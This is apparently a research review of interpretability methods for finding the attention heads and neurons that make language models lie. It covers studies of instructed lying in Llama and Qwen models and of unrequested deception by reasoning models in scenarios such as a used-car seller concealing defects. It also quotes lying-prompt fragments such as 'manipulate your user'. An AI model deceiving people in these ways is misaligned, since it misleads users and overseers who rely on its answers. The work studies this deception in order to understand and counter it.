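| Integrated gradients on the input, five steps | about 6, five with a backward pass |

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) found that a full sweep over the heads of Llama-3.1-8B took 97 minutes on their slowest task. At that rate, selecting 12 heads greedily would take about 19 hours.

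### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit when they described the one for completing sentences with names. A circuit is *faithful* if it reproduces the model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. They measured this as a difference between the circuit's score and the model's, but a ratio is now common, and Mueller and colleagues define it as

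faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(C) is the logit difference with only the circuit intact, m(M) is the logit difference of the full model, and m(∅) is the logit difference with every component ablated. A score of 0 means the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means it matches the full model. In the example, m(∅) is −3.5, m(M) is 1.5, and m(C) is 0.5 for A and B together, so they score (0.5 + 3.5) / (1.5 + 3.5) = 0.8.

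| Search | Heads kept | Logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep, top two | A, B | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Sweep, top three by absolute size | A, B, D | −0.5 | 0.6 |
| Leave-one-out | A, B, C | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Greedy, until the answer changes | A, B or A, C | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Backward pruning, threshold 0.05 | A, B, C, D | 1.5 | 1 |
| Backward pruning, threshold 0.1 | A, B or A, C | 0.5 | 0.8 |
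| Backward pruning, threshold 0.1, D last | A, B, C | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Integrated gradients, positive scores | A, B, C | 2.5 | 1.2 |

The set A, B, C scores 1.2 because it leaves out D, which helps determine the model's answer, so a score above 1 isn't an improvement if the aim is to explain the model. The same thing happens in GPT-2 small. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than ablating only the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit. Some of the other heads must therefore push against the correct answer, at least when the circuit is ablated.

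A circuit is *complete* if it contains everything the model uses for the behaviour. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing the same components from the circuit and from the full model, and checking that the two still performed alike. In principle, one should do this for every subset of the circuit, but a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets. Cheng and colleagues use less computation by keeping only the components outside the circuit and checking whether any of the behaviour remains. In their study of refusal, almost none remained at any circuit size. This check can miss a component that depends on the circuit. If the circuit is A and B, the remaining heads, C and D, score −0.2, so the circuit passes even though it omits C.

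*Minimality* requires that the circuit contain no unnecessary components. If the behaviour to be explained is the honest answer itself, A with B is minimal because removing either head brings back the false answer, and A with C is minimal for the same reason. The two sets are equally small and equally faithful, but they share only A. A behaviour can therefore have more than one minimal circuit, and which one a researcher reports as "the" circuit depends on the search and its stopping rule. Heimersheim and Nanda note that much of the literature claims only to have found a sufficient set, not the smallest one.

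### How the methods rank

Since a larger circuit is usually more faithful, a fair comparison has to account for size. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and plot it against size. The area under this curve is the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR), for which higher is better. The area between the curve and the line where faithfulness equals 1 is the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD), for which 0 is best. Their benchmark covers four models and tasks in name completion, arithmetic, multiple choice and school science, none of which requires the model to lie.

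The table gives some of the CMD scores. Dashes mark combinations that were too expensive to run.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
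| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

EAP-IG-inputs did best on average. Exact patching came first on GPT-2 small but did much worse than its approximation on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have run exact patching on too few examples. They also point out that it still scores each connection separately, and these scores may not predict what happens when many connections change together. Selecting whole components did poorly, partly because including a component counts as including all its outgoing connections.

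Some circuits can fail even when average faithfulness is good. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested 59 EAP circuits, each containing 5% of the model, on the kind of data used to find them. Seventeen had a faithfulness below 0.3, and four did no better than a fully ablated model.

In a 2025 competition using the benchmark, three teams entered eight methods. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report the highest CPR scores for an entry that averaged four existing methods. On the name task in GPT-2 small, it scored 2.43, against 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs. Another entry discarded connections whose scores changed sign between samples and chose among the rest by integer programming, which optimises the whole selection instead of taking the top scores. Its CMD scores were especially good, although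 it did worse than EAP-IG-inputs on multiple choice in Llama-3.1, scoring 0.45 against 0.14.

More recent methods obtain the ranking by training. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) gives each component an adjustable score. Every training step draws a random circuit size k, leaves roughly the k highest-scoring components intact and blends the others towards their activations on the contrasting prompt. Gradient descent then adjusts the scores to preserve the behaviour. One training run yields nested circuits of all sizes. In September 2026 the method led the benchmark's public leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up.

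Since the full model has a faithfulness of 1, an average of 5.6 means that many of these circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that CPR rewards this. They also note that circuits containing more than half the model account for half the area, so even a random ranking scores about 0.25.

*Slaying the Hydra* introduces another trained method, JuntaLearner. It patches heads in sets, makes the heads in effective sets more likely to be drawn again, and gradually shrinks the sets. On the task where the full sweep of Llama-3.1-8B took 97 minutes, training took 14 to 16, though the sweep was faster on smaller models. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report total 1 − CMD scores of 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for Matryoshka attribution across the benchmark's twelve combinations of model and task, where perfect circuits would total 12. Matryoshka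 attribution led on CPR, but most of that lead came from circuits that exceeded the full model's performance.

They also scored circuits on two properties that faithfulness doesn't measure. *Necessity* is the share of the behaviour that disappears when the circuit alone is patched. *Specificity* is necessity minus the average damage to other tasks. In the four-head example, A with B and A with C are equally faithful. But returning A and B to their lying activations in the fully patched run removes 1.2 times the total effect, while returning A and C removes 0.8 times. The next table gives average scores over five tasks in each of three models, with extra weight on small circuits and no credit for scores above 1.

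| Method | Necessity | Faithfulness | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact sweep, signed scores | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Exact sweep, absolute scores | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| EAP, signed scores | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| EAP-IG, signed scores | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

On these measures, patching one head at a time and accounting for the sign of the effect works about as well as the newest method, and the gradient estimates do worse. Integrated gradients, which did best on *MIB*, do worse here than plain EAP. The two comparisons rank different things (connections in one, attention heads in the other) and score them differently, so neither settles which method to use for a new behaviour.

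Faithfulness also doesn't reliably identify the best circuit among those a single method produces. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran four discovery methods 30 times on each of fourteen tasks, producing 1,680 circuits. When two circuits had the same size and came from the same method, the more faithful one sometimes performed worse on held-out tests of behaviour.

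## Which components make a model lie when it is told to?

In 2023, Campbell and colleagues published the first search of this kind for lying. They found that patching activations from an honest run into 46 attention heads of Llama-2-70b-chat, 0.9% of the total, made the lying model mostly truthful. In 2025, *Can LLMs Lie?* instead set parts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to zero to find which ones the models need in order to lie. Removing 12 of the Llama model's 1,024 heads reduced false answers to the rate at which the model errs when it isn't told to lie.

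### Forty-six heads in Llama-2-70b-chat

Campbell and colleagues used statements on six topics: scientific facts, cities, companies, animals, inventions and chemical elements. Each prompt contained a system prompt telling the model to be honest or to lie, a question asking whether the statement was true, and the opening words of the model's reply.

The researchers added opening words such as "Oh that's an easy one! The statement is definitely" because the model's first token was a poor guide to its answer. When the model had to lie about a true statement, it tended to begin with "False", but when it had to lie about a false one, it often began with something like "That's simple!" and reached "true" only later. Comparing the scores for "True" and "False" at the first token therefore showed a strong bias towards "False". The added words made the answer the next token, which reduced this bias.

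The same prompts worked poorly on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of the model, at least by this one-token measure. *Deception and Jailbreak Sequence* reports that Llama-2-7b-chat does give false answers on request in free text, but that it often begins them with "\*wink wink\*" or a similar phrase.

The researchers stored each head's output in the honest run, a vector of 128 numbers, and copied it into the lying run. They began with all the heads in five neighbouring layers, at the last 25 token positions. Patching layers 19 to 23 raised accuracy on scientific facts from 2% to 63%. They also tried blocks of one to four layers, and layer 19 stood out at every block size.

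Those five layers contain 320 heads. The researchers narrowed them down by leaving one head at a time out of the patch and measuring accuracy on 50 of the scientific facts. For most heads, this changed nothing, but leaving out any one of 46 lowered accuracy. Patching only these 46 gave 83% accuracy on the full set of scientific facts, compared with 64% for all 320. One possible reason is that some of the other heads work against the honest answer, since leaving out any one of them raised accuracy. The researchers also suggest that patching so many heads may add noise.

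The 46 heads are about a quarter of the way through the model's 80 layers. Campbell and colleagues measured how much each layer's attention output contributes directly to the logit difference. Layers before 40 contributed little or nothing, and layers 45 to 75 contributed most. The heads must therefore affect the answer indirectly, by changing something that later components read.

Two other methods also identified this part of the network. Probes trained to tell true statements from false ones under the honest prompt often still worked under the lying prompt in the early and middle layers, with accuracies of up to 90%. After about layer 23, the accuracy of many fell, in some cases to 10%, because they labelled most true statements false and most false statements true. The other method, concept erasure, makes the smallest change to activations that prevents any linear classifier from separating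 true statements from false ones. Erasing truth from five layers at a time affected accuracy most at layers 19 to 23 and 25 to 29. All three methods were tested on the same model and the same statements, so their agreement is weak evidence about other models or other kinds of question, although Campbell and colleagues call the methods independent.

The effect also depended on how many token positions they patched. These are the results for scientific facts:

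| Positions patched, counted from the end | Accuracy of the lying run |
|---|---|
| None | 4.4% |
| Last 1 | 8.8% |
| Last 5 | 35.2% |
| Last 10 | 35.2% |
| Last 15 | 70.4% |
| Last 20 | 81.1% |
| Last 25 | 83.0% |
| Last 30 | 83.0% |

Patching the final position alone did almost nothing, even though the model computes its answer there. The largest gain came from positions 11 to 15. The prefix takes up roughly a dozen tokens, so these positions probably include its first words and the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. *Can LLMs Lie?* found that the same kind of marker plays an important role.

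### Other prompts and topics

Campbell and colleagues found the 46 heads using one lying prompt, one prefix and one topic, then tested the same heads more widely. The table below gives the lying run's accuracy, in per cent, before and after they patched in honest activations. The row labels are key words from the lying prompts. The "lying manner" row used a prefix that begins "Sure thing, I can follow your instructions", and the others used the "easy one" prefix.

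| Lying prompt | Facts | Cities | Companies | Animals | Inventions | Elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "deceitful artificial intelligence" (used in the search) | 4.4 → 83.0 | 4.5 → 68.8 | 3.1 → 72.1 | 5.1 → 63.5 | 19.7 → 40.2 | 15.1 → 46.0 |
| "in a lying manner" | 2.5 → 98.1 | 2.7 → 99.1 | 0.8 → 98.4 | 5.8 → 94.2 | 7.9 → 89.0 | 19.4 → 91.4 |
| "manipulate your user" | 2.5 → 78.0 | 2.7 → 55.4 | 1.6 → 60.5 | 2.9 → 62.0 | 12.6 → 39.4 | 9.4 → 36.7 |
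| "in a deceptive manner" | 8.2 → 88.7 | 10.7 → 75.9 | 2.3 → 97.7 | 24.1 → 76.6 | 14.2 → 61.4 | 30.2 → 54.0 |

Patching raised accuracy in all 24 cells, often by a lot, but in four of them accuracy stayed below 50%, each time on inventions or elements. With the "easy one" prefix, even the honest model gets only 65% of the statements about elements right, so the 46% reached with patching is about three fifths of the way from the lying run to the honest one. On inventions, the honest model gets 81% right, and patching reaches 40%, only a third of the way. The heads found on scientific facts therefore transfer less well to inventions.

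An appendix gives results for more prompts, using eight lying instructions with three prefixes each on the six topics, for a total of 144 combinations. In 30 of them, the patched model's accuracy stayed below 50%, and 23 of those were again on inventions or elements. The wording of the instruction can greatly change how much the lying depends on these heads, even when accuracy before patching is the same. With the "easy one" prefix, the instructions to answer "in a lying manner" and "in an inaccurate manner" both gave 2.5% accuracy on scientific facts, but patching raised it to 88% for the first and only 44% for the second.

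The researchers also tried noising with the same heads, which changed the honest run's accuracy as follows:

| Lying prompt | Facts | Cities | Companies | Animals | Inventions | Elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "deceitful artificial intelligence" | 96.2 → 19.5 | 83.9 → 48.2 | 98.4 → 9.3 | 89.9 → 13.1 | 81.1 → 35.4 | 64.8 → 40.0 |
| "in a lying manner" | 99.4 → 32.7 | 99.1 → 41.1 | 98.4 → 79.1 | 97.8 → 59.1 | 93.7 → 65.4 | 89.2 → 64.0 |
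| "manipulate your user" | 96.2 → 18.2 | 83.9 → 7.1 | 98.4 → 3.9 | 89.8 → 28.5 | 81.1 → 35.4 | 64.7 → 17.3 |
| "in a deceptive manner" | 96.2 → 71.1 | 83.9 → 75.9 | 98.4 → 95.3 | 89.8 → 62.8 | 81.1 → 85.0 | 64.8 → 71.9 |

Campbell and colleagues conclude that patching can make a lying model honest and an honest model lie, but this depends on the prompt. Patching activations from the lying run into the honest run lowered accuracy below 50% in 14 of the 24 combinations of prompt and topic. With "in a deceptive manner", accuracy never fell below 50%, and it rose on two topics. For that prompt, the 46 heads are sufficient to restore most of the honest answers but not necessary to keep them, so other components must also be able to support the honest answer. "Manipulate your user" shows nearly the opposite pattern, because patching restores the truth less well in the lying run but has a strong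 effect in the honest run.

### How secure is the list?

With 50 statements, each answer counts for two percentage points, so no smaller change can be measured. If leaving out a head would make the model answer 2% of all statements wrongly, there is a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) that a sample of 50 contains none of those statements. The chance is 61% for a head that affects 1% of statements and 8% for one that affects 5%. The search would therefore find most of the heads with large effects, but which heads appear at the lower end of the list depends heavily on the sample. If leaving out a head changed exactly one answer in 50, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate would be about 0.05% to 11%.

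Scoring heads by accuracy makes this worse, because the search could miss a head that has a modest effect on every statement but changes no answers, and could list a head with a tiny effect because the logit difference for one statement happened to be close to zero. Averaging the logit difference over the same 50 statements would have used the data better. Campbell and colleagues don't report a second search on different statements, which would have shown how many of the 46 heads come up again. They also searched only 320 of the model's 5,120 heads, and leave-one-out misses heads that can replace each other.

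The evidence is much better for the set of 46 heads as a whole than for the individual heads. The published percentages for scientific facts fit a set of 159 statements, of which the patched model got 132 right. Even if those 132 include all 50 statements used in the search, the model got 82 of the other 109 right, or 75%. The results on cities, companies and animals were also good, and they used none of the statements from the search. But there is no comparison with random sets of 46 heads from the same five layers, so one can't tell how much of the effect depends on these particular heads and how much would come from patching any 46 heads in those layers.

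### Zeroing parts of smaller models

*Can LLMs Lie?* used questions with short answers, such as "What is the capital of Australia?", with or without an instruction to lie. The researchers first applied the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's residual stream into token scores as if it were the last layer's. They looked at the tokens between the question and the answer. In a chat model, these tokens belong to a fixed template that ends the user's turn and starts the assistant's. They carry no information about the question, and the researchers call them dummy tokens.

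In one example where the model was told to lie, the late layers at the question mark favoured "Canberra", the correct answer. Two positions later, at a template token, they were divided between "New York", "Sydney" and "Perth". At the last position, the model chose "Melbourne". The researchers call these early candidates rehearsals, and they also found them in honest runs.

To test whether the template tokens matter, the researchers set the MLP outputs at those tokens to zero, five neighbouring layers at a time, and averaged the results over 200 prompts. Doing this in roughly the first 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's 32 layers made the model lie much less and often give the correct answer. The effect was greatest around layer 2. In honest runs, the same intervention had little effect apart from a drop around layer 2, which the researchers attributed to their scoring not recognising the truth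 when the model worded it differently.

They also blocked attention between selected positions, which stops information from passing directly from one to the other. These experiments suggest a route in two steps:

1. The template tokens collect information from the words that ask for a lie and from the subject of the question ("Australia").
2. The last token reads the result from the template tokens.

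Blocking either step reduced lying. In the Llama model, the template tokens collect this information at about layers 10 to 15. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct showed a similar structure later in the network, though the paper gives the range as layers 13 to 23 in one passage and 10 to 20 in another.

The researchers then zeroed individual attention heads in layers 13 and 15 of the Llama model, one at a time, over 50 prompts. Very few of these 64 heads mattered. Head 23 in layer 13 and head 8 in layer 15 had the clearest effects. In Qwen, similarly few of the 84 heads scanned in layers 11, 13 and 15 mattered.

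They then chose 12 heads from the whole Llama model by greedy addition, scoring each candidate by the probability of the correct token. This has an advantage over counting false answers, because damage that made the model produce nonsense would not raise the score. With all 12 heads set to zero, the model told to lie was about as likely to give a wrong answer as it was in an ordinary run. Because greedy selection picks the best of about a thousand candidates 12 times, it favours heads that happen to suit the prompts used in the search. The fairest test of such a set is therefore on new prompts.

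One token is not enough to judge a longer answer, so the researchers had another language model score each response from 1 (the truth) to 10 (the most convincing lie). Scores of 4 to 6 meant a lie that was easy to see through, and scores of 7 or more meant a good one. They also measured how far the activations at each token lay along a direction computed from pairs of honest and lying prompts. In dishonest answers, the values were highest at the words that made up the lie. They were low in layers 0 to 10, varied a lot in layers 10 to 15, and were steadily high after that, which fits the depth found with short answers. This measurement shows where lying is visible in the activations but not which components cause it. The researchers also intervened by steering the model along such directions.

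A one-token measure can also miss what a longer answer goes on to say. *Deception and Jailbreak Sequence* quotes Llama-2-70b-chat agreeing that Death Valley is the highest point in the United States, then adding a "sarcasm alert" and calling the statement false. Judged by its first word, the answer is a lie, but someone who read all of it would not be misled.

### Is the effect specific to lying?

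*Can LLMs Lie?* concludes that this use of the template tokens is unique to lying, because zeroing components there did little harm to honest answers. But the lying condition differs from the honest one in two ways. The model has to state a falsehood, and it has to follow an instruction that overrides its usual answer. An honest answer to a simple question needs no such instruction, and in the Australia example "Canberra" was already the top-ranked answer before the template began. If zeroing the template tokens merely stops the instruction from reaching the last position, the model would give its usual, true answer, and its failure to follow the instruction would look like honesty.

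One could test this with instructions that change the answer without making it false, such as "answer in French" or "name the largest city instead of the capital". If zeroing the template tokens also made the model ignore those instructions, the effect would be on instruction-following in general.

Campbell and colleagues tried a prompt that comes close to such a control. They told the model to output "True" if the statement was false and "False" if it was true, without mentioning lying. If the model had complied, its answers would have been the same as under a lying prompt. It mostly didn't comply, and its accuracy on scientific facts stayed between 81% and 91%. On inventions, however, accuracy fell to 46% with the "easy one" prefix, and patching the 46 heads raised it to 71%. This closed about 70% of the gap to the honest run, compared with a third on the same topic under the prompt used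 to find the heads. The gap was smaller here, and the result covers only one topic with one prefix, but it suggests that the heads do more than respond to requests for deceit.

Campbell and colleagues write that the reversal they observed might represent truth, intent, something more general such as the choice of answer token, or an abstraction that nobody can interpret. Yang and colleagues later found a similar reversal when a model had to describe a scene from another person's viewpoint, a task that involves no falsehood.

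### Restoring the truth or removing the lie

Patching and zeroing can select different heads even in the same model. In the lying run, a head may push towards the false answer, or it may fail to contribute something that it contributes in the honest run. Suppose that three heads add the following amounts to the logit difference (correct answer minus false one), and that their effects simply add up:

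| Head | Contribution in lying run | Contribution in honest run | Gain from zeroing | Gain from patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | +2 | +3 | +5 |
| B | 0 | +4 | 0 | +4 |
| C | −3 | −3 | +3 | 0 |

Both methods find A. Only patching finds B, which pushes the model toward the true answer in the honest run and contributes nothing in the lying run. Only zeroing finds C, which pushes the model toward the false answer whatever the instruction, so it isn't specific to lying. This means some of the 46 heads could be like B, and some of the 12 could be like C. To rule out heads like C, one would zero the 12 heads in an honest run and check that accuracy doesn't rise there too.

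Larger models may also have more spare capacity to make up for a missing head. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) compared two interventions on a set of heads involved in both false statements and agreement with users' mistakes. In Mistral-7B, patching these heads restored 19% of the gap between the two runs, and replacing them with their averages moved the result 13% in the expected direction. In Llama-3.1-70B, patching still restored 13%, but averaging moved the result 5% in the wrong direction. Pandey attributes the difference to redundancy in the larger model. If Llama-2-70b-chat is similar, zeroing the 46 heads might not stop it from lying, even though patching them does.

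The two main studies also found the relevant heads at different depths. In Llama-2-70b-chat, layers 19 to 23 are 24% to 30% of the way through the model. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, layers 13 to 15 are 40% to 50% of the way through, and in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the important layers extend well into the second half. There is therefore no fixed relative depth at which to look for lying in a new model. Some of the difference could come from the methods, since one study patched whole blocks of attention at 25 positions and the other mostly examined template tokens.

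### Later head-level studies

Yang and colleagues provide the most direct check on the zeroing results in *Can LLMs Lie?*, because they applied patching to the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They wrote 20 lying prompts, averaged each head's activations over the lying runs, and inserted the averages into honest runs, one head at a time. Most heads had little or no effect. The few with a large effect were concentrated in layers 13 to 15, which include both layers that contained the strongest heads in the zeroing experiment.

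They then ranked the heads and patched the top 1 to 30 together. A few heads produced most of the change in the answer, while equal numbers of randomly chosen heads produced almost none. The study of Llama-2-70b-chat lacks this comparison. But because the random heads could come from any layer, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the top heads from that of their layers.

Because the inserted activation is an average over true and false statements, it can carry the instruction to lie but not information about whether a particular statement is true. Inserting it might therefore switch the model to lying, or it might only erase what the head contributed about the statement. Either would increase the measure used, which is the change in the logit difference as a share of its original size.

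Pandey extended the work to more models. The instructed-lying prompts told a "dishonest assistant" to assert a given wrong answer, and the honest prompts asked for a truthful one. In eight models with between 2 and 70 billion parameters, Pandey used path patching to compare connections from a preselected set of heads with connections from all other heads. In every model, the selected heads restored more of the difference between the honest and lying runs, by a factor of 3.6 in Llama-3.1-70B, 10 in Qwen3-8B, 88 in Gemma-2-2B and 540 in Phi-4. The highest ratios need some caution because they are partly due to the other heads having an effect close to zero. In the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, Pandey measured only the heads' direct effects on the output, since testing the connections between heads would have taken too much computation.

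A second difficulty is that Pandey's lying prompt contains the wrong answer and the honest prompt doesn't. A model can comply by copying that answer, without turning a true answer into a false one, so some of the selected heads may be copying heads. The true/false experiments avoid this problem because both runs contain the same statement and the model has to choose between the same two words.

Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, looked for heads behind deception that nobody had requested. They placed four reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, in five situations where deception could be advantageous. In one, a used-car seller knows about defects that the buyer doesn't. To find where a model becomes committed to deceiving, they cut its reasoning off after a given sentence, generated 50 continuations and counted how many ended in deception.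 They defined a point of commitment as a rise in the deception rate of more than 30 percentage points from one sentence to the next. Between 16% and 58% of the deceptive responses contained such a point, depending on the model, and on average it came a little after the middle of the reasoning.

They used attribution patching to select heads in one situation, then patched those heads at the sentence level. This reduced commitment to deception in the other situations too. The sets contained up to almost 10% of a model's heads, compared with roughly 1% in the two studies of instructed lying.

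The labels in this study come from the rules of each situation, so they don't always show an intent to deceive. In one task, a guide is paid for each instruction it gives to someone in a maze, and any move that isn't on a shortest path counts as deceptive. A model that misreads the maze would get the same label as one that prolongs the route for money. The car seller is a clearer case, because the model has been given a list of the defects it conceals.

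## When does patching point to the wrong components?

Patching is used to find the heads behind a lie by replacing each head's output and checking whether the answer changes. This test can miss an important head because later components may make up for its loss and keep the answer the same. It can also pick out an unimportant head because the replacement value may disturb the rest of the network and change the answer. Even when neither happens, a different sample of prompts may point to different heads.

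### When other components compensate

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues measured the importance of every layer of a 7-billion-parameter language model in two ways. They computed each layer's direct effect, or how much its own output adds to the score of the model's top answer, and they measured how far that score fell when they replaced the output with one from another prompt. The fall should be at least as large as the direct effect, because the replacement also disrupts later layers that use the output. For most prompts and layers, it was smaller. When they replaced the output of one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer than before. In the middle layers, this increase, together with late MLP layers lowering the score less, made up for about 70% of the lost score. Researchers call this self-repair.

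Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair on ordinary text when they removed single heads. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, later changes have made up for the other 0.3. The amount of repair varied widely from token to token, and sometimes exceeded the head's own contribution, so the correct token's logit rose without the head. Perhaps 30% of the repair comes from normalization and needs no response from later heads or MLPs. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller factor, which magnifies everything left in the stream, including other contributions to the same answer.

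A component's direct effect can therefore be a poor predictor of its patching effect. Nadaf ranked components by direct contribution and by patching effect in two reward models, which score other models' answers. The average correlation between the two rankings was −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other.

The best-documented backups are in GPT-2 small, where three name-mover heads copy the right name into the answer. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three changed the logit difference by only 0.28, compared with its original value of 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Ablating all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

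To find the backup heads, Gong and colleagues tested every remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the heads already found, and ranked heads by how much their effect grew. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. As a control, they removed other sets of three heads, picked from 5,000 random sets to match the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. Rankings based on those sets placed a backup above another head only 40% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The backups therefore respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, not to damage in general.

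The method takes about twice as much compute as a sweep, which is practical even for a large model. But it needs a first set of heads to remove, and a sweep may not find one if each of two heads fully compensates when the other is removed.

Self-repair is also easy to blame for a null result that has another cause. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned models to report when someone had added a concept vector to their residual stream. In Gemma 2 9B, ablating the five most important heads of any one layer changed the detection rate by less than 3%, which they call consistent with self-repair. The same result would appear without self-repair if the computation were spread over so many layers that ablating five heads in one of them had little effect.

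In another experiment that supports that explanation, Fonseca Rivera and Africa held attention outputs at their unsteered values in more and more layers. For the concept "anger", the detection score fell from 0.72 to 0.54 with two layers frozen and to 0.39 with thirteen, compared with 0.35 without steering. Establishing self-repair would require showing that other components changed their contribution after the ablation.

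### Components that push the other way

In the model McGrath and colleagues studied, the late MLP layers lowered the score of the top answer, and lowered it less when an ablation had removed the attention output that promoted that answer. This can happen without any new component becoming active, even though it looks like a response to the ablation.

Suppose head A adds 4 to the logit difference (the honest answer's logit minus the false answer's) in the honest run and −4 in the lying run. A later head, N, reads A's output and writes −0.5 times that output.

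| Intervention | Honest run | Lying run |
|---|---|---|
| None | +2 | −2 |
| Zero A | 0 | 0 |
| Zero N | +4 | −4 |
| Insert N's activation from the other run | +6 | −6 |

Zeroing A in the honest run lowers the score by only 2, although A contributed 4, because this also removes N's opposing effect. N cancels half of whatever A writes, so zeroing N makes the honest run more honest and the lying run more dishonest. Taken alone, the first result suggests that N promotes lying, and the second suggests that it promotes honesty.

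Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works like this. They studied true/false verdicts, the format of many lying experiments, in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers set these core neurons to a series of values and expressed each value as a dose λ. A dose of 1 is the neuron's ordinary value, −1 is its value on a matched statement with the opposite truth value, and 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much each later unit contributed to the verdict, and fitted

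contribution = own + γλ

where "own" is what the unit contributes at dose 0 and γ is the slope. A unit with a negative slope is a counterweight, like N.

Of the 81 units that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Straight lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at two others with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. A backup that switched on only after a loss would instead give a flat line followed by a rise. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could influence showed the same linear pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

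Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the change they audited to the rescaling of the residual stream, well below Rushing and Nanda's 30%, though the two figures come from different tasks and measures. Ahmad and colleagues tested only one kind of verdict at one token position, so it is too early to say that all self-repair has a single mechanism. But their evidence is good for true/false experiments, and it means that one ablation in one run is not enough to determine what an opposing component does. That requires keeping the sign of the component's effect, measuring it in both the honest and the lying run, and preferably trying several doses.

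Whether to include such components depends on the aim. Leaving out N strengthens the honest answer, as leaving out D does in the four-head example. This is useful for controlling the model but gives a misleading explanation of it.

### Values the network never produces

On the dose scale, inserting a value v amounts to a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

where m is the midpoint of the neuron's values on the two matched statements, and Δ is its value on the opposite statement minus its value on the current one. Suppose a neuron holds 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one. Zeroing it during the true statement gives 2(2 − 0) / (1 − 3) = −2, a signal for "false" twice as strong as the false statement itself produces. During the false statement, zeroing gives +2, which doubles the signal for "false" that was already there. An experimenter who meant to remove the neuron's information has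 pushed both answers in the same direction. The smaller the difference between the two values, the more extreme the dose.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a set of 12 neurons that passes most of the usual tests but doesn't carry the information one would expect. The small model Qwen3-0.6B had to choose which of two cities was a country's capital. Zeroing the 12 selected neurons reduced the logit difference by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. The selected neurons' effects were nearly additive, and zeroing them on ten new questions reduced the logit difference by 24%.

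But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, the logit difference hardly changed. The activations were almost constant across questions, with a typical magnitude of 2.5 and a typical deviation of 0.12. Zeroing the neurons removed a constant that the model depended on. Nothing suggests that they held information about a particular country or its capital. Comparing the neurons with random ones cannot reveal this, because it shows only that the selected neurons matter more than others, not why.

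One defence is to use replacements that disrupt the model less. Resampling, which Yavuz used, inserts activations from other real inputs. Optimal ablation, which Ahmad and colleagues cite as a response to the problem, inserts the constant that harms performance least. Nadaf's software instead flags patched activations that lie unusually far from the model's activations on ordinary inputs, and treats the flagged ones with a large effect as suspect.

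In a study of lying, the results of these replacements depend heavily on which inputs are used. A head that carries only the instruction to lie would have much the same activation on every question under that instruction. Resampling from other lying runs would therefore leave the instruction in place, and the head would seem to have no effect, as Yavuz's neurons did. An average or an optimal constant computed only on lying prompts would have the same problem. To test whether a head carries the instruction, one has to insert its activation from a run with a neutral or honest instruction.

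### Is the truth only a fallback?

In *Can LLMs Lie?*, zeroing 12 heads stopped the model from lying. Those heads may have helped to produce the lie, or zeroing them may have disrupted the processing of the prompt, so that the model defaulted to its most familiar answer, which happens to be true.

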